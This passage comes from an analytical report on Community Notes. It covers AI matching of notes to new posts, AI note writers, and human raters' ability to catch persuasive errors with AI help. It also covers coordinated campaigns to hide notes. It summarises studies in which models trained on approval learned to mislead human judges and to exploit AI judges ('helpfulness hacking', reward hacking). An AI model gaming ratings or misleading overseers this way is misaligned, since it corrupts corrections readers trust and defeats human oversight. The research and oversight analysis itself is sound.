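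That autumn, ProPublica and the Tow Center studied false posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. X told them that it had since improved its matching of images and video. After that change, in the first week of November, the median time before a note became visible fell to just over five hours. Better matching may have contributed, since an existing note can appear almost immediately on a new copy of an image or video.

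Claims made in words are harder to match. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes from X could be reused on Bluesky, a smaller social network. They started with Helpful notes on X posts from one week in May 2026 and removed those that depended on an image or on who had posted, which left 340 claims. At least 140 of the claims (41.2%) also appeared on Bluesky, in 916 matches. In 47.8% of the matches, X's note was already Helpful when the Bluesky post appeared. In the others, the median wait for X's note to become Helpful would have been about half a day.

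Arora and colleagues' system first discards posts that don't resemble any noted claim, then finds the three most similar notes for each remaining post. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judges whether any of the three applies. On a test set with equal numbers of applicable and inapplicable notes, 96.0% of the matches it accepted were correct. When the researchers ran the whole system on 1.8 million Bluesky posts from another period and checked a sample of its matches, 72.6% were correct. In a real stream, most candidate notes don't apply, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them produces many wrong labels.

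More than a quarter of the labels would therefore have been wrong, which is too many for a platform to display without further checks. The task is also hard for people. The two researchers who judged the sample initially agreed on only 74.2% of the matches, though some of their disagreements came from simple reading mistakes.

### When a small change makes the note wrong

A professional fact-check usually restates the claim and gives a date. A Community Note often leaves both to the post above it. One of Arora and colleagues' examples is a post claiming that temperatures in a country are reaching 55°C "today". Suppose the approved note says, "Current measurements show a high of 43°C." Software might find that note similar to each of these later posts:

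| New post | What changed | What the note would do |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 55°C there right now", on the same afternoon | Only the wording | Correct a false claim |
| "Temperatures are reaching 50°C today", a week later, when they are | The date and the number | Contradict a true claim with an old measurement |
| "Road surfaces there are reaching 55°C today" | What someone measured | Dispute a claim about roads with a figure for the air |

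Raters were right to approve the note on the original post. The error came entirely from the match, so rating the note more carefully would not have prevented it.

Software can match a photograph perfectly and still attach a needless note. A note saying "This image is AI-generated" remains true wherever the image appears. But a note saying "This flood happened in 2019" is useful only under a post that presents the photograph as new, and is pointless under one marking the flood's anniversary.

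Arora and colleagues also describe a post that reads "That guy is only sorry because he got caught." Their system matched it with a note about a celebrity's apology, although the post didn't name anyone. The model had taken the man's identity from the note it was supposed to be checking. They suggest that a model first establish that both posts concern the same person and event, using replies or quoted posts if necessary, and only then check whether the note answers the new claim. If the model could not identify the subject, it would not match a note to the post.

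### Who approves the match?

In Arora and colleagues' system, people judge the note, and a model decides whether it applies to a new post. X's image notes divide the work similarly, except that the writer first chooses to make the note about the image. When Meta's software finds an identical or nearly identical post in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the note belongs there too, and adds it only if enough of them agree. This takes more of the contributors' time, but it gives them a chance to notice a changed date or a joke.

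Li and colleagues raise the possibility of letting users reject a match without rejecting the note, and of labeling notes that have been adapted. They leave open whether AI should make small edits on its own. In the temperature example, adding a date to the note would be a small edit that prevents a misunderstanding. Replacing 43°C with a new measurement would look just as small, but it would put a fact that no rater had approved under a label that people trust.

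A reused note also needs a way to be withdrawn. Nearly a third of the notes that X displays later disappear. The most repeated claim in Arora and colleagues' data matched 31 Bluesky posts, and if raters on X changed their minds about a note reused on those posts, every copy would have to be removed. Bluesky's users would have had no part in the decision to show the note or to withdraw it, so X's raters would be deciding which corrections appear on a platform they may not use.

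## Can human raters catch a persuasive note that is wrong, and can AI help them?

Leaving the final decision to raters prevents errors only if the raters notice them. Errors are harder to notice when the notes come from models that have learned what earlier raters approved. In laboratory experiments, people miss many well-presented errors. AI can help them find more, but some kinds of AI help lead them to find fewer.

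### What a writer learns from approval

Suppose a post says that unemployment in a state doubled last year, when it actually rose from 4% to 5%. Two notes correct the post, and both link to the same government report:

- Note A: "This is nonsense. Unemployment rose from 4% to 5%."
- Note B: "State figures show that unemployment held steady at about 4% last year. Monthly numbers often move for seasonal reasons."

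Note A is rude but accurate. Note B is polite, but it is wrong because its writer took the figure from the previous year's column.

Raters who check the report give A a 1 and B a 0. The others can judge only the wording, and their ratings average 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. If both camps behave alike, the global mean is 0.2 and the penalties are negligible, a note's helpfulness score is its average rating minus 0.2. With c as the share of raters who check the report,

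score of A = 0.4 + 0.4c

score of B = 0.7 − 0.9c

| Raters who check the report | Score of A (accurate) | Score of B (wrong) | Note that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.61 | B |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.43 | A |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.25 | A |

Training on these scores favors B, the wrong note, unless at least 23% of raters check. Even if 30% check, B clears the 0.40 threshold for Helpful status. Bridging doesn't help, because raters in both camps make the same mistake. X's extra rule about notes that raters call "incorrect" might stop B, but only if enough of the raters who checked chose that reason.

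These numbers are invented, but low rates of checking are realistic. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of a chatbot's sources only 22 to 28% of the time. Someone who does open a report can still miss the right column.

Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

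Training also changes which errors remain. The writer loses reward only for mistakes that raters notice, so those are the mistakes it learns to avoid. The low rejection rate of AI notes on X could therefore mean that the notes are accurate, or that their remaining mistakes are hard to see.

### Does training on approval mislead people?

The best-known test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that Li and colleagues want to adapt for notes. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students up to ten minutes to judge each program.

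Training the models raised human approval of their work by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but hardly made the work more correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and with subtle errors about cause and effect. Their programs had fewer of the faults people usually look for but were harder to read.

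In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which stood in for human judges during training, was never given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to about 72%.

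They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but it suggests when the effect is likely. The reward model could not compare an answer with the story, so it could reward only how convincing the answer sounded. Similarly, a rater who never opens a note's source can judge only how convincing the note sounds.

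Newer work has found the same problem with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while the answers became less accurate, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The same could happen on any platform that trains an AI note writer on simulated ratings.

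*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes a similar failure to an incomplete goal, which rewards a model for changing people's beliefs without specifying how. A reward based on how helpful people rate a note is incomplete in much the same way, because it leaves out whether the note is true.

### What help would look like to a rater

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge AI's work. For someone rating Note B, they might look like this:

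| Kind of help | What the rater would see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by confidence | Nothing new, but a model sends people the notes it is unsure about | The model is confident and wrong |
| Evidence without a verdict | The two relevant columns of the report | The rater misreads them or becomes too suspicious |
| Critique | A warning that the 4% figure belongs to the year before | The critic invents a flaw in a good note |
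| Debate | The same warning, followed by another model's defense of the note | The better arguer wins with the wrong answer |

### Sending hard cases to people

Routing by confidence worked well in one study of factual claims, *Human-AI Complementarity* by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. Careful human raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed.

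The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of ordinary raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences added about 30 correct judgments and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences.

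Later studies found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about facts, long texts and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

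*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement from combining people and AI. On 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. A perfect router, which always picked the correct answer when either had it, would have been right 78.0% of the time. The routers it tested did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

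Routing therefore depends on a model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that reads the wrong column of a table won't necessarily be less confident, so routing could keep Note B away from the people who might catch the mistake.

X already sends every submitted note to raters, so it could use a model's confidence only to assign more raters, or more experienced ones, when that confidence is low. This would save less time than letting the model decide the easy cases, but raters could still reject a bad note that the model had rated as good with high confidence.

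### When a displayed verdict makes raters worse

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged sentences. One group worked without help, while others saw the AI's search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict, confidence or some combination of these.

People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

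Splitting the sentences by whether the AI was right shows why. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had got wrong, accuracy with quotations was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

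Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting AI advice that is wrong, and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting advice that is right. If the advice is to approve a note, over-reliance can make a false correction public, and under-reliance can keep a good one hidden.

Showing people several possible answers from an AI doesn't reliably prevent them from over-relying on it. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at the questions the AI had answered wrongly.

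Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers in random order, with a reason for each. With this assistance, group accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Claude Sonnet had got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the questions the model had got right. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy could miss that its raters were catching far fewer of the model's errors. The study did not establish that the assistance caused these differences, but they fit Jain and colleagues' results.

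Explanations can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Each person saw eight claims and could open two documents behind each verdict. People most often named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the system also gave a written explanation.

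Showing evidence without an explanation also has a drawback. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Those who saw an AI-written explanation trusted the answers more and missed more errors, while those who saw relevant passages tended to rely on the answers too little. For notes, showing only passages could lead to fewer false corrections but also fewer correct ones.

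Even people who check may not get an independent answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A rater on X could similarly ask Grok about a note that Grok had drafted.

The best form of help may also change with experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, the average person's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. An aid that helps new contributors could therefore make the experienced ones X relies on most less accurate.

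### Critique and debate

A critique gives the rater a specific fault to check. Li and colleagues suggest that a critic could look for misrepresented sources, search for counter-evidence and test the note's logic. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an early critic model from OpenAI, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

If most notes are accurate, a critic would raise many false alarms, just as an automated checker does when most posts are accurate. If 30 of 1,000 notes were wrong, and the critic objected to 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones, about four in five warnings would be mistaken. Raters who trusted the warnings would reject many good notes, and raters who learned to ignore them would no longer benefit from the critic.

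In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that when debaters could read a text the judge could not see, debate worked better than a single adviser with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024, again with a hidden text. Experiments without a hidden text gave less consistent results. Raters can open a note's sources, but those who don't have time to read them are in a similar position to the judges who could not see the text.

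*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what raters do. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and had them judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. The judges could question the models in both.

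| | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

A persuasive note resembles the single adviser because it presents one side and cites sources for it. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, and about half of these people changed their minds. This is some of the most direct evidence that a well-argued falsehood can mislead people who would otherwise have been right.

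Debate helped people with both kinds of prior beliefs. Among skeptics, though, its advantage over the single adviser was not statistically significant.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, with roughly equal numbers holding true and false general beliefs about each topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate helped, but people were still unreliable, because 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers.

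Debate did not help in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. People who saw two full AI analyses, one for each verdict, did no better than unaided raters and significantly worse than those who saw only quotations. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and many people may have ignored the analyses because the display had twice as much text as the next longest one. Participants also couldn't ask questions, unlike the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study.

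A platform can't assume that AI judges would respond to a debate as people do. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Testing debate on AI judges would therefore not show whether it helps human raters.

Critics could also help earlier, while a writer is still in training. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solutions' accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but sacrificed some nuance.

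This experiment shows that a critic can learn to exploit a judge, just as a writer can. Because it used an AI judge and problems with definite answers, it doesn't show that the method would produce more accurate notes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised AI grew stronger.

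### Many raters, one assistant

Crowd judgment works partly because different people make different mistakes. If all raters use the same assistant, the group can become less accurate even as each rater becomes more accurate.

Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of judging a note correctly, independently of the others, and the majority decides. An assistant is right 80% of the time, and everyone follows it:

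| Number of raters | Chance that an unaided majority is right | Chance that the majority is right if everyone follows the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 80% |
| 21 | 83% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

Each rater gains 20 percentage points, but the larger groups do worse because extra people who repeat the same answer add no information. The unaided figures are optimistic, since real raters read the same news and share some misconceptions, so they are never fully independent even without AI. Raters also wouldn't all follow the assistant every time.

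Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they coincide. The correlation was 0.41 between unaided people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. People therefore contribute something that a second model does not. When AI assisted people, their errors became more like the model's.

A shared assistant causes a further problem for a bridging algorithm. If raters in both camps approve a note because the same model recommended it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the model's recommendation. Raters who followed the assistant often enough would also develop similar rating histories, whatever their politics. The algorithm might then place them near the middle of the political line, where it gives their approval a lot of weight.

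People seem to judge more independently when they see evidence without a verdict. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, individuals who saw quotations were right about the 280 difficult sentences 75.1% of the time, but their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. If they had all made the same mistakes, voting would not have helped. Using these votes for the difficult sentences raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some participants had been in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the high score.

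Asking raters for a first judgment before showing them any assistance could also help keep their judgments independent. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this because earlier research found that it can reduce over-reliance. A platform could keep both ratings to see how often the assistant changed people's minds and in which direction. It could also show the assistant to only a random half of raters, then compare aided and unaided judgments of the same note.

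It may also be better for raters not to confer. Carro and colleagues compared ways of combining several people's judgments after a debate. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This favors X's practice of collecting separate ratings.

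### Has any platform tried this with raters?

All the experiments on assisted judgment described here took place outside the platforms, mostly with paid participants. No platform appears to have published a test in which the people who rate its notes were given critiques, debates or evidence without a verdict. Li and colleagues presented help for raters as a subject for future research, and the system Miller and colleagues describe has no AI to help raters check a note.

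X's collaborative notes come closest, but there it is mostly people who help the AI.

Time is one obstacle. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study lasted about 11 minutes, whereas R Street Institute assumed that an ordinary rating takes a minute and a half. A note effectively needs ten ratings, so volunteers would spend nearly two hours on it instead of 15 minutes. In Jain and colleagues' last experiment, raters who saw quotations took about four minutes per sentence, or 40 minutes for ten ratings. Debate would therefore be practical only for a few important notes, such as those on posts that are spreading quickly.

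Showing raters the evidence would be easier to introduce, because the Community Writer already captures the cited pages for some of its notes and X could display the relevant passages. A person or a model would still have to choose those passages, and a model that had misread the source might choose the wrong ones.

It is also unclear how much such aids would help when raters resist a correction for political reasons, as they apparently did with the notes on the Los Angeles vote count. The gains among skeptics in Rahman and colleagues' study offer some hope, but those skeptics, unlike volunteers scrolling past a note, had agreed to spend several minutes hearing both sides.

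A platform could test this by asking consenting raters to judge a mix of correct notes and notes with planted errors, and giving them different kinds of help. X could keep these notes out of public view, as it does with AI writers' practice notes. The results would show how often real raters catch a persuasive mistake, which current figures on helpful ratings cannot show.

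## Can a small group of raters capture the result?

Raters who work together might try to hide a correct note or get a wrong one shown. Succeeding once would cause an error on a single post, but a group that could do it reliably over a long period would have captured the system. A bridging algorithm makes it hard for one political camp to get its own notes shown, but it also makes it easier to hide a note. The organized campaigns that reporters have found on X mostly try to hide notes.

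### Why hiding a note is easier

A note needs support from both camps, so either camp can block it. Suppose again that raters form two camps with rater factors of −1 and +1, and that 90 of a note's raters belong to one camp and 10 to the other. If each camp's ratings average 0.7 and the global mean is 0.2, the helpfulness score is the midpoint of the two averages minus the global mean, or 0.50, which is enough for Helpful status.

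If four more people from the larger camp rate the note 0, the score hardly changes (0.49). If the four come from the smaller camp instead, that camp's average falls to 0.50 and the score falls to 0.40, which is the threshold. Bridging removes the larger camp's advantage in numbers, but it gives each member of the smaller camp more influence.

A group can hide a note without getting it rejected by keeping it in Needs More Ratings, where every note starts. Even a delay may be enough, because posts get most of their reposts early. A partisan group that wants to get a bad note shown has a harder task, since it needs approval from people who usually disagree with it.

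Indicator points out that the need for agreement can encourage good sourcing but also gives partisans a strong incentive to block notes. In its example from India, a misleading post accused the politician Rahul Gandhi of calling all Hindus violent. Some contributors argued that the post needed no note, and nine days later it still had no visible correction. These contributors may not have coordinated. Organized campaigns are hard to prove because sincere disagreement can produce the same ratings.

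### How much depends on the most active raters

A minority of very active people supplies most of the ratings on Community Notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, up to December 2025, and found that about 20% of the raters had given 80% of the ratings.

They also estimated raters' political leanings from how they rated notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts. The most active tenth of raters were much more polarized than the rest and tended to favor Republicans, while the average rater leaned slightly toward Democrats. Active raters also returned to the same authors more often than expected by chance.

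Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters and ran X's scoring code again. Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (3%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status. Removing the top 10,000, still less than 1% of raters, changed the results much more. Only 69% of the notes that had Not Helpful status in either the original run or the new one had it in both.

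This shows that the system depends on a small group, but not that the group controls it. The 4,587 notes presumably disappeared because the ten people had supported them, so their ratings had helped get those corrections shown. The test also allowed old notes to change status, whereas X normally locks a status after two weeks. Still, a handful of people could affect thousands of notes by rating differently or quitting.

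### A simulated takeover

Real ratings can't show how many good notes a group has suppressed, because nobody knows which notes deserved to be shown. Truong and colleagues at Indiana University avoided this problem by running simulations in which they set each note's true quality. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X.

One main measure is the suppression rate, the share of deserving notes that the algorithm withholds. The other is the pollution rate, the share of shown notes that do not deserve to be shown because their true helpfulness is below 0.40 or they are too one-sided.

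When every rater rated every note, pollution was 7.0% and suppression was lower. Truong and colleagues report that both rates were 30 to 40% when the ratings had realistic gaps, even with only honest, unpolarized raters. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe suppression as above 40% in all conditions.

A pollution rate this high is less serious than it sounds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes deserve to be shown, and the algorithm shows 120 of them along with 64 of the other 800. It has shown only 8% of the undeserving notes, but those 64 make up 35% of the notes shown. Many of them may also have come close to deserving it. In the baseline simulation, the notes shown were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been shown.

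Among honest people, pollution rose to almost 80% when the notes were highly polarized but fell when the raters were highly polarized. Both error rates rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. When raters varied widely in how readily they called notes helpful, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of deserving notes.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who deliberately rate down notes they recognize as helpful:

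| Share of bad raters | What they rate down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | Every deserving note | No deserving note appears, and every note shown is undeserving |
| More than 20% | Deserving notes, about 70% of the time | The same |
| About 20% | Every deserving note from one side | That side's deserving notes all disappear, while the other side's are unaffected |
| 5 to 19%, depending on how polarized and selective the honest raters are | Every deserving note from one side | At least 90% of that side's deserving notes disappear |

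The attack in the third row comes closest to capture, because the group controls one side's corrections while the rest of the system seems to work normally. The share of the targeted side's notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, so a platform could treat such a sudden fall as a warning. But the platform would first have to classify notes by side correctly, and the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during the attack.

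Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse at 12% to X's rater filter, which removes people who disagree too often with the algorithm's first answer. The filter removed nearly all bad raters while they were rare, but stopped working once there were enough of them to change that first answer. Switching the filter off hardly changed the error rates, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

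Another possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the model identifies the main division among raters. Without strong political camps, that division might be between the bad raters and everyone else. The bad raters would then count as an opposing camp, and every note would need their approval, even though they are only about an eighth of all raters.

The 12% figure also depends on the strong assumptions that bad raters always recognize a deserving note, always rate it down, and are as active as everyone else. About 605,000 people a month write or rate notes on X, so 12% would be roughly 73,000 people, which would be difficult to organize and keep secret. A group that cares about only a few notes needs far fewer people, since six can supply 12% of the ratings on a note that has 50.

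The simulations included the core formula and the rater filter but left out X's other safeguards, such as its search for raters who behave suspiciously alike and its requirement of enough helpful ratings from each side. Adding these would probably reduce pollution but might not reduce suppression, because most of them only add conditions that a note must meet before X shows it.

### Five accounts in a British election

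Indicator reported on a group of X accounts that seem to have worked together to remove notes for political reasons, possibly the first documented campaign of its kind. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts defended 84 posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

The accounts regularly wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. They also voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. An unusually high share of the notes they targeted lost Helpful status.

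This is good evidence that the accounts worked together, but weaker evidence that they caused the notes to disappear. Nearly a third of displayed notes disappear anyway, and the share is higher for notes on political posts. Other Conservative supporters were presumably rating the same notes. Rerunning X's scoring code without the five accounts' ratings would be a stronger test, as Nudo and colleagues did for the most active raters.

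Indicator acknowledges that the group's arguments weren't always wrong and that it sometimes failed. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and neither X nor the two main parties responded before publication. Influencing 84 posts during one campaign is also much less than lasting control, though a campaign may need influence for only a few weeks.

Other groups recruit openly, like the Telegram channels described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025). Shadow of Ezra, for example, asked subscribers to vote down a note correcting an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. Public appeals are easier to find than private networks. But the people who respond may be real contributors with ordinary rating histories, so checking their identities would not stop them.

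### Getting a bad note shown

Bridging protects better against capture by a small group, but not completely. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford and X's Community Notes team, found that a small number of coordinated ratings could lift some low-rated notes over the core model's threshold. X has deployed mitigations.

Besides requiring a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side, X already had other safeguards around the core model:

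- Software looks for groups of people whose ratings are suspiciously similar. X can discard their ratings or score notes again without them.
- X calculates each note's score a second time without the most active 0.1% of raters. If that score is too low, the note has to gather more ratings. This partly addresses the dependence that Nudo and colleagues found.

The new safeguard separates ratings that X asked for from those that people gave on their own. X asks for ratings by sending contributors notifications about some notes and showing them a feed of notes that need their help. It now calculates an additional score from only the ratings it asked for. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note. Members of an organized group can't choose which notes X asks them to rate.

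These safeguards do much less against a group that wants to hide a note. Discarding suspicious ratings could restore a note that those ratings had hidden, but the other safeguards can only withhold notes. Requiring a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side may also give such a group another way to hide a note.

### Weighting raters by their record

X's rater filter either keeps a person's ratings or removes them all. *Contributor Scores*, a copy of X's documentation, gives the formula for the underlying score:

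rater score = (ratings that matched the final status − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / all ratings counted

Someone whose ratings matched the outcome in 75 of 100 cases would have a score of 0.75. If that person had also rated one clearly abusive note helpful, the score would fall to 0.65, just below the 2022 version's cutoff of 0.66. A person just above the cutoff has as much influence as one with a perfect record.

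Goyal and colleagues propose a more gradual approach that gives each rater a quality weight:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (quality weight × note quality) + (rater factor × note factor)

The model replaces the note intercept in X's formula with "note quality" and lets each person's weight vary, whereas X's formula in effect gives everyone a weight of 1. To estimate a person's weight, the model subtracts the parts of their ratings that leniency and viewpoint explain, then measures how strongly what is left rises and falls with note quality, as estimated from everyone's ratings. People who vote by party, rate at random or always give the same answer get low weights.

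Since the model knows no independent truth about the notes, it estimates weights and note quality together. The note's score becomes

note quality = sum of (weight × remainder) / (sum of squared weights + penalty)

Suppose eight honest raters each have a remainder of 0.6 on a good note, and two attackers each have a remainder of −0.6. With equal weights and no penalty, the note scores (4.8 − 1.2) / 10 = 0.36 and misses the 0.40 threshold. If each attacker has half the weight of an honest rater, the note scores (4.8 − 0.6) / 9 = 0.47 and passes.

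Goyal and colleagues show that giving more weight to people whose ratings are easy to predict would backfire. Consistency can look like reliability, but committed partisans are among the most predictable raters. The weights Goyal and colleagues use are almost unrelated to how extreme a person's political position is (a correlation of −0.075).

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Raters differed moderately in their sensitivity to quality, with 98% of weights between 0.48 and 1.45. These differences were fairly stable for active raters. When the researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated sensitivity separately in each, the estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only at 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

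The new model needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. Ratings are scarce, so this could help honest notes appear sooner even if nobody attacked the system. However, the test covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, far more than most notes get. It also measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong estimate would still have looked accurate.

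In simulations where the true quality of each note was known, the new model estimated quality more accurately than the standard model. When 30% of raters gave no information about quality, the new model's average squared error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the standard model. With no such raters, the difference was small (0.101 against 0.107).

Goyal and colleagues also simulated two kinds of attack on the real ratings. In the first, they replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with ratings that were partisan, random or always "helpful". The weights separated these raters from honest ones very well, with an AUC of about 0.96.

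The second attack was closer to the British case. One hundred groups each targeted good notes from the opposing side and rated all of them 0. The researchers measured how far the attacks moved the notes' scores under each model. Their protection figures use squared distances, which make the improvement look larger, so the last column converts them to typical distances:

| Raters in each group | Reduction in squared movement | Reduction in typical movement |
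|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 39% | 22% |
| 80 | 31% | 17% |

The method therefore reduces the damage but does not prevent it. It protects least against the smallest groups, which are the easiest to organize. One reason may be that the attackers had rated normally before. A person's weight depends on their whole history, so ten hostile ratings change it only slightly. The test doesn't show how many of the targeted notes would have lost Helpful status.

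Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people could build up a good record and then misuse it. A large enough group could also distort the estimates of note quality that the model uses to score everyone. The researchers suggest studying weights that depend more on recent behavior, which would make it harder to rely on an old reputation.

Weights can also penalize an expert who notices a flaw before most raters do, because the expert will look unreliable unless later ratings move toward the expert's view. Goyal and colleagues expect ratings to move this way as correct information spreads, but on a specialized subject it may never spread. To the broader worry about unequal influence, they reply that rating notes is a way of gathering information, so it shouldn't have to follow the rules of an election.

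### Would AI-run accounts change the balance?

X does not let AI writers rate notes, but someone could still use software to run what looks like an ordinary volunteer's account. There seems to be no documented case of a network of AI-run raters so far. Selvam and colleagues point out that none of the notes programs offers a public interface for submitting ratings, which makes automation somewhat harder.

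AI would mainly save labor, since one person can rate only so many notes a day, while software could run many accounts at once. It could also make the accounts harder to recognize. Identical wording was one sign that the five British accounts were connected, and a language model could easily have varied it. Quality weights would also lose some of their value, because maintaining a respectable record on many accounts would take less effort.

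A group that uses AI to cast ratings still needs accounts that X will accept. Selvam and colleagues estimate that keeping eligible accounts is the main expense of a coordinated campaign, and that casting the ratings costs very little even by hand. Cheaper ratings alone would therefore not change the total much. AI makes a larger difference to a group that already controls many accounts but lacks the people to run them.

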